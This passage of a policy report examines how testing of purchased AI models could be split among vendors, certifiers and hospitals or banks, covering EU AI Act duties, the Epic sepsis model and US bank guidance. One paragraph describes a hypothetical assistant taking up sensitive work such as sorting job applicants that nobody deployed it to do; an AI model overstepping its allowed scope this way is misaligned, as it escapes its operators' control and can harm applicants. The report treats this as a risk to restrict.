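Some tests are hard to assign because the party with the information isn't credible. The vendor has the training data, so it can most easily check whether the model trained on a set of test questions, but buyers have little reason to take its word. One remedy is to split the test so that one party produces the evidence and another checks it. For example, the vendor could search its training data with a program the certifier wrote, or the certifier could repeat a random tenth of the vendor's tests.

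Privacy law can make it harder to divide a test between the certifier and the deploying institution. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a lending model rejects good applicants from one ethnic group more often than from others. The bank has the applicants' records and sets the score they need. But outsiders may doubt the bank if it reports no bias, because finding bias could bring lawsuits. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lets deploying institutions use sensitive personal data to look for bias when no other data would do. One condition is that no other party receives or gets access to the data, which seems to stop the bank from giving the records to a certifier under this provision. The certifier could still review the bank's method or test the model on invented applicants.

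A small hospital may meet all three conditions for a test on its own scans but have nobody who can design it. The certifier could supply a kit with instructions, a scoring program and a minimum number of cases. The hospital would run the test itself, and its results would be comparable with those of other hospitals.

| Party | What it tests | What else it does | Why this party |
|---|---|---|---|
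| Vendor | Every version during development, including known weak spots | Documents limits, repairs faults, announces changes in advance | It can see and alter the model |
| Certifier | The vendor's claims, and properties that matter to all users, with secret questions | Publishes the version, the standard, the result and what it did not test | Buyers can believe it |
| Deploying institution | The model on its own cases and in its own workflow | Sets thresholds, trains staff, monitors use, reports faults | It has the cases and controls the use |

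The certifier should report faults but leave the repairs to the vendor. The deploying institution will often notice a fault first, and should report it to the certifier as well as the vendor so that other buyers hear of it.

### One certificate, two hospitals

Suppose a certifier correctly reports that a screening model flags 90% of patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). Two institutions buy the model: a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, and a general hospital where 2% do.

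| Per 1,000 patients | Specialist clinic | General hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 69% | 16% |

The last row follows from a general formula, in which prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

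The certificate is accurate in both places, but a doctor at the clinic can take an alarm as a probable diagnosis, while a doctor at the hospital has to expect about five alarms in six to be false. If the hospital knows its prevalence, it can calculate this proportion from the certificate before it runs the model. Only a local test can show whether the 90% figures hold at the hospital, where patients may have milder disease or the scanners may be older.

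The hospital may then want a different threshold, the score at which the model raises an alarm. Suppose a higher threshold lowers sensitivity to 80% and raises specificity to 97%. The hospital would get about 29 false alarms per 1,000 patients instead of 98, and 35% of its alarms would be right. But it would miss four cases instead of two. The hospital has to decide whether that is a good trade, because the answer depends on how dangerous the disease is and how many alarms the staff can follow up. The certifier can help by publishing the model's sensitivity and specificity at several thresholds.

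Local testing is also much better at finding false alarms than missed cases. The hospital's doctors would follow up the 116 patients per 1,000 whom the model flagged anyway, and this shows how many alarms are right. To find the two missed cases, the hospital would have to re-examine the other 884 patients. Certifiers can measure misses more easily because they can collect confirmed cases from many hospitals.

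### Changes that nobody tests

This division assumes that the institution uses the product the certifier tested, but buyers often alter it. *Powering LLM Regulation through Data* (Pasfield, 2025) argues for certifying the product that users see, not only the language model inside it, and compares testing the model alone to approving a drug after examining only its ingredients. Under this proposal, experts would write typical questions for each use, along with correct answers. The certifier would publish some for practice and keep the rest hidden for the test.

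Pasfield concedes that nobody could certify every use. If 200 institutions each set up the same ten models in their own way, there would be 2,000 products. A certifier can reasonably test a product that a vendor sells to many buyers in the same form. For anything else, whoever makes a change should test it first, since they know what they changed and can undo it.

When a bank fine-tunes a general-purpose model on its own customer letters, it creates a version that nobody has tested. The bank should check how well this version does its job. But fine-tuning can also weaken the model's safeguards, and the bank can't repeat the certifier's tests of those because it doesn't have the secret questions. If only a few customers fine-tune the model, the certifier could repeat its tests on each version. If thousands do, the vendor that runs the fine-tuning service should test every version automatically,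 and the certifier should check a sample.

Many products also use document retrieval, in which the software searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to the model. Suppose the search finds the right hospital guideline 95% of the time, and the model answers correctly 95% of the time when it has the right guideline and never when it doesn't. Each part could pass a 95% standard, but the product would be right only about 90% of the time. The hospital should test the search and the model together, because it chose the documents and can correct them.

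Added tools let a model take actions, such as making a payment. Whoever adds a tool should test the system with the tool switched on, in a copy where mistakes do no harm. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a harder case, in which the vendor of a general-purpose assistant gives it the ability to plan and use other software. (The paper is part of a think-tank series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.) Inside a customer's systems, the assistant might then begin to do sensitive work, such as sorting job applicants, that nobody deployed it to do. The vendor can't test for every task the assistant might take up, and the customer may not realise there is anything to test. The customer should therefore restrict which of its systems the assistant can reach, and test before widening that access.

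A vendor can also update a model without telling anyone. It should announce the change, but a hospital can check for itself by running the same 200 old scans through the model every week. If an update changes 2% of the model's answers, the chance that at least one of the 200 answers changes is 98%. The check doesn't show whether the model has become better or worse. It works less well for chatbots, which may answer the same question differently each time. Brundage and colleagues want automated monitoring of this kind for the parts of AI systems that change fastest.

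Products from different vendors can interfere with one another's work. In another of Schnurr's invented cases, a hospital connects four AI systems from different companies. One rates how risky an operation would be for each patient. A second uses the rating when it suggests doses of anaesthetic. A third monitors patients after surgery and applies looser alarm limits to those with a low rating, so that nurses get fewer false alarms. The fourth uses the third system's warnings to help manage beds and discharges.

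The vendor of the rating system then updates it, making it more accurate for elderly patients. If it now rates 80% of patients as low-risk instead of 70%, 100 more patients in every 1,000 get the looser alarm limits. The monitoring system hasn't changed, but it may now warn nurses too late about some of those patients. Only the hospital has all four systems, so it should test the combination. To do this, it needs notice from the vendor and, preferably, both old and new ratings for a few weeks. If many hospitals use the same combination, a certifier could test it once for all of them.

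In such cases, it is easy for nobody to take responsibility because every company can truthfully say that its own part passed. Testing the connections costs money, and a vendor that finds a problem there may have to fix something it didn't cause. A practitioner who helps deploying companies prepare for the EU's rules reports, in IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, that many of them dismiss their own duties as "the vendor's job". A contract can prevent some of this by naming who tests each connection and who must be told about each change.

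### Providers, deployers and notified bodies in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides some of these duties. It calls the vendor a provider and the deploying institution a deployer. Its nearest equivalent to a certifier is a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated to check products against EU law. The strictest duties concern high-risk systems, which include AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and AI in some products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

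As of December 2026, the duties on high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but in July the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the applicable date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives vendors a reason to sell early and then avoid improvements that would count as significant changes.

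Providers have more duties than deployers. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, they must put each high-risk system through a conformity assessment before sale, to check that it meets the Act's requirements. They must also declare that the system complies, attach the CE marking, register it where the Act requires and correct faults.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what deployers must do:

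- follow the provider's instructions
- assign trained people with enough authority to oversee the system
- make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative
- monitor the system, and stop using it and report it if they suspect a serious risk
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

The article does not require deployers to measure a system's accuracy on their own cases before using it. The general hospital in the screening example could meet all of these duties on the first day without knowing that most of its alarms would be false. Monitoring would probably reveal the problem within weeks, but the Act bases monitoring on the provider's instructions, so vague instructions could lead to poor monitoring.

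The Act also lets a provider test a high-risk system in real conditions together with future deployers before the system goes on sale. The July amendment extends this to AI in products such as medical devices. Joint testing suits a scan-reading model well because it lets the vendor test the model on the hospital's patients.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. This applies even if the deployer sells nothing. A company that licenses a general-purpose chatbot and, without altering it, builds a tool that ranks job applicants would be a provider for the third reason.

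Schnurr shows how uncertain the boundary is with the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then also uses the system to choose employees for promotion, feeds in their attendance records and adds a feature that judges applicants on video. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. It is less clear what should happen if the retailer only retrains the system on the past year's applications, or lowers the score an applicant needs, using settings the vendor provided.

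That uncertainty affects the hospital that wants a different alarm threshold. Much depends on whether the vendor foresaw the change in its original assessment. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define that assessment, and so who bears the cost of later ones. If the vendor assessed the model at a single threshold, every hospital that needs a different one might have to do its own assessment. If the vendor assessed a range, hospitals could choose a threshold within it. The range is the same for all users, so the vendor should test it and a certifier should check the results.

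When a deployer becomes the provider, the original vendor loses that role for the altered system. Under the July amendment, the vendor must still supply technical documents, explain the system's known limits and ways it can fail, and give targeted access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers are not to turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor should reasonably not have to support a use it has ruled out, but if vendors of general-purpose models put such a clause in every contract, a company that builds a hiring tool anyway will have all the provider's duties without a right to the information it needs.

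Companies that supply parts of a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on what information, access and help they will give. The European Commission text exempts free, open-source tools but not general-purpose models. Breaching these duties is also punishable by fines in the European Union. It is unclear whether the agreements would cover four separate products that a hospital connected itself.

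### Why most providers assess themselves

For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit scoring, no notified body takes part. The provider instead follows a procedure that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* calls "internal control". As set out in DATUREX's *Annex VI*, the provider checks that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documents, and confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring after sale match those documents. The result is a vendor's declaration rather than third-party certification, so a hiring tool can carry the CE marking without any outside testing.

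Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, are the only listed use that can require outside assessment. A provider that has fully applied the official European standards may assess its own system. A provider generally needs a notified body if those standards don't exist or it has applied only part of them. It can usually choose the body, so it could look for a lenient one. For systems meant for the police or immigration authorities, a public authority does the assessment instead.

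AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the product's own law. If medical-device law requires a notified body to assess the stroke-detection model, that body would also check the AI Act's requirements. The July amendment clarifies that if a product's law lets manufacturers rely on official standards instead of a notified body, they don't need one merely because the product contains high-risk AI.

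The European Commission's *Recital 125* explains why lawmakers relied so heavily on self-assessment. Professional certifiers had experience with product safety, but other uses of AI carried different kinds of risk, so lawmakers limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The worry about certifiers' capacity is reasonable, since compulsory assessment by people who don't understand hiring software would cause delays and worthless approvals. But self-assessment leaves the final judgement to the vendor, whom buyers have the least reason to believe.

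The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses without a new act of parliament. According to Mishcon's *Article 43*, it must consider how well internal control protects people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The capacity condition could delay an extension for a long time, because assessors have little reason to hire experts in credit scoring or recruitment until somebody requires assessments in those fields. Large buyers could create some demand by asking for independent certificates in their contracts.

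### Whether certificates and local tests undermine each other

Hospitals and banks may stop testing a model themselves once they see a certificate, since some institutions already leave their own duties to vendors. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns more generally that badly designed outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. A hospital might likewise keep a certificate mainly to protect itself in court.

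Certification is meant to reduce some testing, so that 200 hospitals do not repeat the same work. It does harm if hospitals also drop the tests that only they can do. A certifier can discourage this by stating on the certificate's first page what it did not test, such as the share of alarms that will be right at a given hospital. Buyers often ignore such statements, so a contract that delays the final payment until the hospital has completed a local test would probably work better.

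Certification is still useful when every hospital tests the model itself, because a small local test can catch only large problems. Suppose a hospital has 50 confirmed cases of the disease and decides to investigate if the model finds fewer than 40. If the model's sensitivity there is 90%, the hospital will investigate needlessly about 1% of the time. The test will catch a fall in sensitivity to 70% about 92% of the time, but a fall to 85% only about 12% of the time.

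A certifier with 2,000 confirmed cases could easily tell a model that finds 85% of cases from one that finds 90%, but it wouldn't notice that the model fails on one hospital's old scanner. The certificate gives the hospital a figure to compare its own result with. Without that figure, finding 42 of 50 cases could mean either a mediocre model or a good one with slightly bad luck.

The objection is much stronger for a bank that has fine-tuned a model so heavily that no other institution uses anything like it. That bank would learn little about its own version from a certificate for the original model, and would do better to pay an outsider to test the fine-tuned one.

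## How hospitals and banks test models they buy

Hospitals and banks bought predictive models long before chatbots existed. Hospitals use them to spot patients who are getting worse, and banks use them to predict which borrowers will default. In both sectors, the buyer is responsible for decisions made with the model, even though the vendor keeps its workings secret.

### The Epic sepsis model in 2021

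In sepsis, the body's extreme reaction to an infection damages its organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has it. Epic Systems, whose software 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021, sold a model that scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals had switched it on before researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's records.

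Researchers tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on records from 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's information sheet, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. An AUROC of 0.63 means the model scored a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time.

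The table shows what happened when a score of 6 or more counted as an alarm.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It raised an alarm in 18% of all stays, and staff would have had to check about eight of those patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had also spotted many of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time, so the model gave one useful warning for every 38 patients it flagged.

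The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came mostly from differing definitions. Epic counted a case as sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well by that measure by recognising patients whom doctors are already treating. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and ignored scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, who led the work, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but answered a less useful question. Epic disputed the study. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, so a shortage of data was not the problem.

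An independent certifier using Epic's definition would probably have confirmed Epic's figure, so for this model a clinically sensible standard mattered at least as much as an independent tester.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests of the same version of the Epic sepsis model produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, although these hospitals have the most to gain from a good warning.

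### The second version at four health systems

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can fine-tune on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it first. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's alarm threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

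| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that triggers an alarm | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients flagged per 1,000 (approximate, calculated from the other rows) | 190 | 150 | 85 | 55 |

This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were fair, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. But Michigan could not have used an average to set its threshold. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Michigan's own threshold was 14, which would have given Emory's staff many more false alarms.

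The model also can't give a reliable score in the first hour without the result of a common blood test. Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis before then, who made up 30% of the cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If those patients count as misses, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. The difference depends on how quickly each hospital draws and processes blood, which a certifier testing the model elsewhere can't know.

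The accuracy figures may be a little too high, because doctors could already see the alarms, and an alarm may have prompted the orders for antibiotics and blood cultures that the researchers counted as signs of sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals adopted the new version, so the effect was probably small. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether fewer patients died, and they could not say how the model performs without fine-tuning.

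With perhaps 95 fine-tuned versions in use, a certifier could test the fine-tuning procedure at a dozen varied hospitals instead of testing every version, and publish the range of results. A hospital whose own result fell outside that range would know that something was wrong with its version or its test.

Many hospitals don't do such tests. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them. Testing appears more common in a survey of executives at 27 health systems, where 92% reported testing AI before deploying it (Pennic, 2026, *CCM and KLAS Research Report*). But only 44% had a dedicated data platform for testing, and 17 respondents complained of relying on manual workarounds such as spreadsheets. The survey was also small, and "testing" can mean anything from trying a demonstration for an afternoon to running a study like the one above.

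### The plan for a network of assurance laboratories

In December 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals, technology companies and start-ups, proposed a national network of laboratories to test medical AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *Assurance labs urgently needed as healthcare AI expands* describes the laboratories as a shared resource, intended to make up for differences in hospitals' capacity for testing. CHAI later spoke of about 30 laboratories, spread across the country so that their data would reflect its regions and populations. They were to be based at member institutions such as Duke, Mayo Clinic and Stanford, according to Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit*.

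Critics objected to who would run the labs. The investment firm a16z and others argued that people from Google, Microsoft and Mayo Clinic dominated CHAI's leadership, and that large technology companies would gain control over which products reached the market. Republican members of Congress made a similar complaint on behalf of small businesses. A start-up would also have had to give its model to a lab inside an academic hospital that might be developing a competing model. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that the labs were later scrapped.

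In October 2024 about 80 people from member organisations met to discuss the plan. They were still asking who the laboratories' customers would be, who would pay and how the laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest. By early 2025 the plan had collapsed. Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, now calls it a misstep, because hospitals turned out to want help monitoring models after buying them more than they wanted tests beforehand. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals had told Anderson that overseeing a handful of models was already costing it millions of dollars a year.

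That explanation is plausible for big hospitals, which can try a model themselves before buying it. It is less convincing for small hospitals, which have the most to gain from an outside test but would have struggled to pay for one.

The closest thing to a working laboratory is a service that a company called BeeKeeperAI started in May 2025. It tests heart-failure models from different vendors on de-identified records from two medical schools, Icahn at Mount Sinai and Morehouse. The models run inside BeeKeeperAI's secure environment, so the institutions that supply the data do not have to run the tests. This partly addresses the worry about rivals, although those institutions could still choose which records to supply. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* notes that the service can't provide local validation, so a hospital in Oregon, for example, would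 still have to check the model on its own patients.

Political attacks then damaged CHAI's standing. In October 2025 two senior US health officials accused it of acting as a "quasi-regulatory" body, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called it a cartel. Microsoft and Amazon left. In February 2026 CHAI asked the companies it had certified to stop calling themselves certified, according to one of them. It now runs a partner programme, and many of the partners sell software for overseeing AI inside a hospital.

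In July 2026 CHAI launched a project to help public health agencies evaluate generative AI (PYMNTS, *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI*, 2026). Anderson has since turned to the test programmes, or sandboxes, that some states are setting up. In December Anderson said the industry's biggest obstacle was a lack of proof that its tools work (Hughes, *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, 2026). The abandoned laboratories were supposed to supply that proof.

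The American Heart Association is working with a company called Dandelion Health on a narrower laboratory, which would test only models that predict heart disease and related conditions. A narrow laboratory needs fewer kinds of data and fewer specialists. It can also settle one set of definitions thoroughly, and definitions are where the first test of Epic's model went wrong.

### What the Joint Commission asks hospitals to check

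The Joint Commission is the main private accreditor of US hospitals. With CHAI, it published guidance on AI on 17 September 2025, according to AHA's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025). Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* is addressed to hospitals and does not assess any product. Its advice on testing covers the whole period of use:

- Before buying, ask the vendor how it tested the model and looked for bias, and whether it will tune or validate the model on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients.
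- Check for bias on local data, with the vendor's help if necessary.
- After installation, keep validating the model, and do so more often if it influences clinical decisions.
- Agree with the vendor on who monitors the model, and how each side will tell the other about updates and errors.
- Report incidents, without identifying the hospital or patient, to an independent body that can warn others.

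The last item could solve a problem that certificates can't. If 20 hospitals each notice one odd result after an update, only someone who sees all 20 reports will recognise a pattern.

The guidance sets no minimum number of cases, pass mark or schedule. Hospitals are to make sure that models are "appropriately tuned and/or tested on local data", which could allow a hospital to rely on the vendor's tuning without a separate test. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, omits the tuning option from its summary of the recommendations and lists only testing on local data.

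In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate for organisations that use AI responsibly. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, the certificate does not validate or certify individual products. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), in New Jersey, was the first health system to earn it.

Joint Commission officials told Healthcare Dive that they had deliberately avoided detailed requirements. They considered specifying who should sit on a hospital's AI committee but dropped the idea because in a small hospital the chief operating officer may also fix the boiler. Limited staffing is a sensible reason not to require a large committee, but a weaker reason not to set a minimum for testing, because a hospital that validated its sepsis model on 50 patients could hold the same certificate as one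 that used 5,000.

### Whether accreditation improves care

Evidence on ordinary hospital accreditation gives little reason to expect much from a certificate of this kind. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state inspectors reviewed instead, using data on more than four million patients aged 65 or over.

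| Within 30 days | Accredited | State-reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |

Only the difference in medical readmissions met the study's own standard of statistical significance. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those with other private accreditors.

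The study can't show what accreditation causes, because hospitals choose whether to seek it and the two groups differ in size and location. It also compares two kinds of inspection, and a hospital that nobody inspected might do much worse than either group. Still, a study of this size would probably have shown some sign of a large effect of accreditation on older patients' survival. The new AI certificate may have a similarly small effect unless it changes what hospitals measure.

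### Sending the model to the data

Local tests would be more useful if hospitals ran them in the same way and pooled the results. Wong and colleagues did this manually with four health systems, each of which ran the same analysis on its own records without sending out any patient data.

Federated testing automates that approach by sending the model to each hospital's data. One platform for it is MedPerf, which Karargyris and colleagues (2023) describe in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*. A test goes roughly as follows:

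1. A committee chooses the task and supplies two programs, one that converts every hospital's records to the same format and one that scores the answers.
2. Each hospital prepares its data and the correct answers on its own computers.
3. The vendor packages its model so that it will run on any of those computers, and each hospital downloads it.
4. The hospital runs the model and the scoring program, checks the results and decides whether to release them. Only the results leave the building.

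A certifier could publish both the pooled score and the spread in scores between hospitals. Buyers of Epic's second version would have learned more from the spread than they did from the pooled score.

This arrangement protects the patients' records better than it protects the model, because the model's weights end up on computers that the hospital controls, so a vendor might insist on a secure enclave at each site. The certifier can't see the records, so it has to trust each hospital's diagnoses. If one hospital's doctors would call a case sepsis and another's wouldn't, the model will seem to perform differently at the two hospitals even if it behaves identically. The certifier could check for such differences by sending every hospital the same 100 anonymised cases to diagnose and comparing the answers.

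### What US supervisors expect of banks

Banks have had written guidance on purchased models for much longer. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. The agencies accepted that vendors would keep code and methods secret, but told banks to validate the models anyway. Banks were to get evidence from the vendor about a model's design and testing, compare its predictions with what happened to their own customers, and have a contingency plan in case the vendor stopped supporting it.

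On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists several other documents they withdrew at the same time, including 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

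The main expectations for purchased models remain. The bank should understand the model's design, the data behind it and its performance, and monitor whether it stays accurate. "Internal or outside parties" may validate the model, so the bank can hire a specialist but should oversee the work. The section on vendors no longer mentions contingency plans, but a bank that relies on one vendor's model to approve loans would be unwise to drop its plan for that reason.

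The most important test compares a model's predictions with what actually happened, which a buyer can do without seeing how the model works. Suppose a vendor's model predicts that 300 of a bank's 10,000 past borrowers would default within a year, but 390 did. If borrowers default independently of one another, chance alone would rarely move the number by more than about 35, so the model probably understates the risk for this bank's customers. The bank could raise every prediction by 30%, ask the vendor to recalibrate the model or choose another one. It should also repeat the test on several years of data, because many borrowers default together in a recession.

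A bank that tests a model on past loans knows which borrowers repaid but not which rejected applicants would have. A model that wrongly rejects good applicants can therefore look accurate. The bank can partly make up for this by changing one fact at a time about an invented applicant to see how the model's answer changes, or by comparing the vendor's model with a simple one that its own staff built.

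The 2026 guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to get something changed. This is harder with a purchased model, because a bank's experts can refuse to use it but can't make the vendor rewrite it unless the bank is a very large customer.

The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and generally let smaller banks follow their own procedures.

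### The gap for generative AI

The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a neural network that predicts defaults from loan applications, but not a language model that summarises the same applications for a loan officer. For such tools, the agencies tell banks only to let their existing risk management guide them.

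The agencies planned to ask the public about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026). The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must sort out many concerns themselves in the meantime.

The exclusion leaves banks without a common method for the tools they find hardest to test, though there is a reasonable case for waiting. Comparing predictions with outcomes works well for a model that produces a number, but a summary has no single correct answer, and rules written in early 2026 might soon have become outdated. A cautious bank could still apply the same principles, for instance by having staff check 500 of the summaries against the original applications and count how often the model left out something that would have changed the decision.

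### A certificate for banks' models

In July 2020, the FDIC asked for comments on a shared solution, a voluntary scheme in which one body would set standards and certifiers would check vendors against them. The scheme might also have certified "certain aspects of the models themselves", according to Reg Report's *To promote new technologies, agency considers voluntary certification program for setting standards* (2020).

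The FDIC hoped that certificates would let more community banks work with technology companies and make better use of its supervisors' time, the ABA Banking Journal reported. ICBA (2020), the community banks' trade association, said certification could help banks find partners and reduce the burden of vetting on both sides. The 2026 guidance does not mention such a scheme, though a certifier could be one of the "outside parties" that help a bank with validation.

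A certifier could check that a credit model's code matches the vendor's documents, that small changes in an application don't cause large changes in the score, and that the model predicted defaults well on loans pooled from many banks. It could also spot when many banks are exposed to the same weakness, which no single bank can do. If 300 banks use the same model and it underestimates the risk of one kind of mortgage, they will all lend too much on those mortgages at once. The guidance asks each bank to look for shared weaknesses among its own models, but a bank has no list of the other banks that use the same models.

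The same example shows a danger of certification. If a certificate made one vendor's model the safe choice, more banks would buy it, and a mistake in the model would do more damage. A bank supervisor might reasonably want two or three certified models, built on different data, in wide use.

### What each sector could share

| | Hospitals | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| When the buyer learns the truth | Often within days | After a year or more |
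| What a local test tends to miss | Patients the model did not flag | Applicants the bank rejected |
| Official advice on local testing | Joint Commission guidance, voluntary | SR 26-2, not enforceable in itself |
| Attempt at shared testing | CHAI's laboratories, abandoned | FDIC's scheme, only a request for comments |
| Work that stays local | Thresholds, staffing, speed of blood tests | Fit to its borrowers, limits on use, contingency plan |

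A certifier would mainly save hospitals the work of designing a good test. Suppose an organisation needs 400 hours to validate the sepsis model from scratch, including 300 to define sepsis and to write and check the analysis. The 95 organisations that use the second version would need 38,000 hours in total. If a certifier did the 300 hours of shared work once and published the method, the total would fall to 9,800 hours, and the organisations could compare their results.

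Banks would save less on design, since most large ones already have staff who validate models, but they would gain more from pooled data. A bank that makes 500 loans a year to small farms and sees ten default would need many years to learn whether a model works for farmers. A certifier with records from 50 such banks would have about 500 defaults from a single year. The 2026 guidance probably wouldn't apply to a bank that small, which would also be the least able to repeat the certifier's work.

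## What a certificate covers, when it lapses and who is liable

A hospital that buys a certified model needs to know which product the certificate describes, which uses it covers and whether it is still in force. If the model harms a patient, the patient may sue the vendor, the hospital or the certifier, and a court will have to decide how much weight to give the certificate.

### A specimen certificate

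Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure and to state the assumptions behind their findings. The example below applies that idea to a fictional product.

| Entry | StrokeMark 3.2 |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Build 3.2.07, with the hash of its software files |
| Settings | Alarm threshold 0.40; vendor's standard image processing |
| Standard | Stroke Detection Standard, 2026 edition: at least 95% of strokes found, false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy scans |
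| Tests | 2–13 November 2026, on 2,000 stroke scans and 4,000 healthy scans from 14 hospitals |
| Result | Pass: 96% of strokes found, false alarms on 8% of healthy scans |
| Access | Outputs only, on a computer the certifier controlled |
| Intended use | A second check on adults' CT brain scans, with a radiologist reading every scan |
| Not tested | Children, MRI scans, portable scanners, how quickly staff respond to alarms |
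| Valid until | 30 November 2027 |
| Lapses earlier if | The vendor changes the model or its image processing, anyone retrains it, or it fails the certifier's monthly check |
| Current status | See the certifier's public register |

A hospital that runs StrokeMark on its own computers can calculate the hash of its copy and compare it with the one on the certificate. If StrokeMark runs on the vendor's computers, the hospital can't do this and has to rely on the certifier's checks or its own.

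The settings matter because a hospital that raised the alarm threshold to 0.60 would no longer get the certified performance, even though the software was unchanged. For a general-purpose model, this entry would be much longer because it would have to cover the standing instructions, the safety filters, the tools the model can use and how long it may reason before answering. Two banks could use the same version of such a model with different settings and see quite different behaviour.

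### Why certificates for AI age quickly

Unlike a kettle, an AI product can change after it is certified and sold. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as the vendor adjusts the model or the software around it and as people start using it differently. They want findings to expire automatically when an important assumption behind them stops being true.

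A certificate can also go out of date while the model stays the same. Hospitals buy new scanners that produce slightly different images. Testers discover a better way of prompting a general-purpose model and draw out an ability that the certifier missed. Test questions leak, so a high score on the same test may later reflect only memorisation.

### Three rules for a model updated every month

Suppose the certifier tests the January version of StrokeMark, and the vendor then releases a new version on the first of every month.

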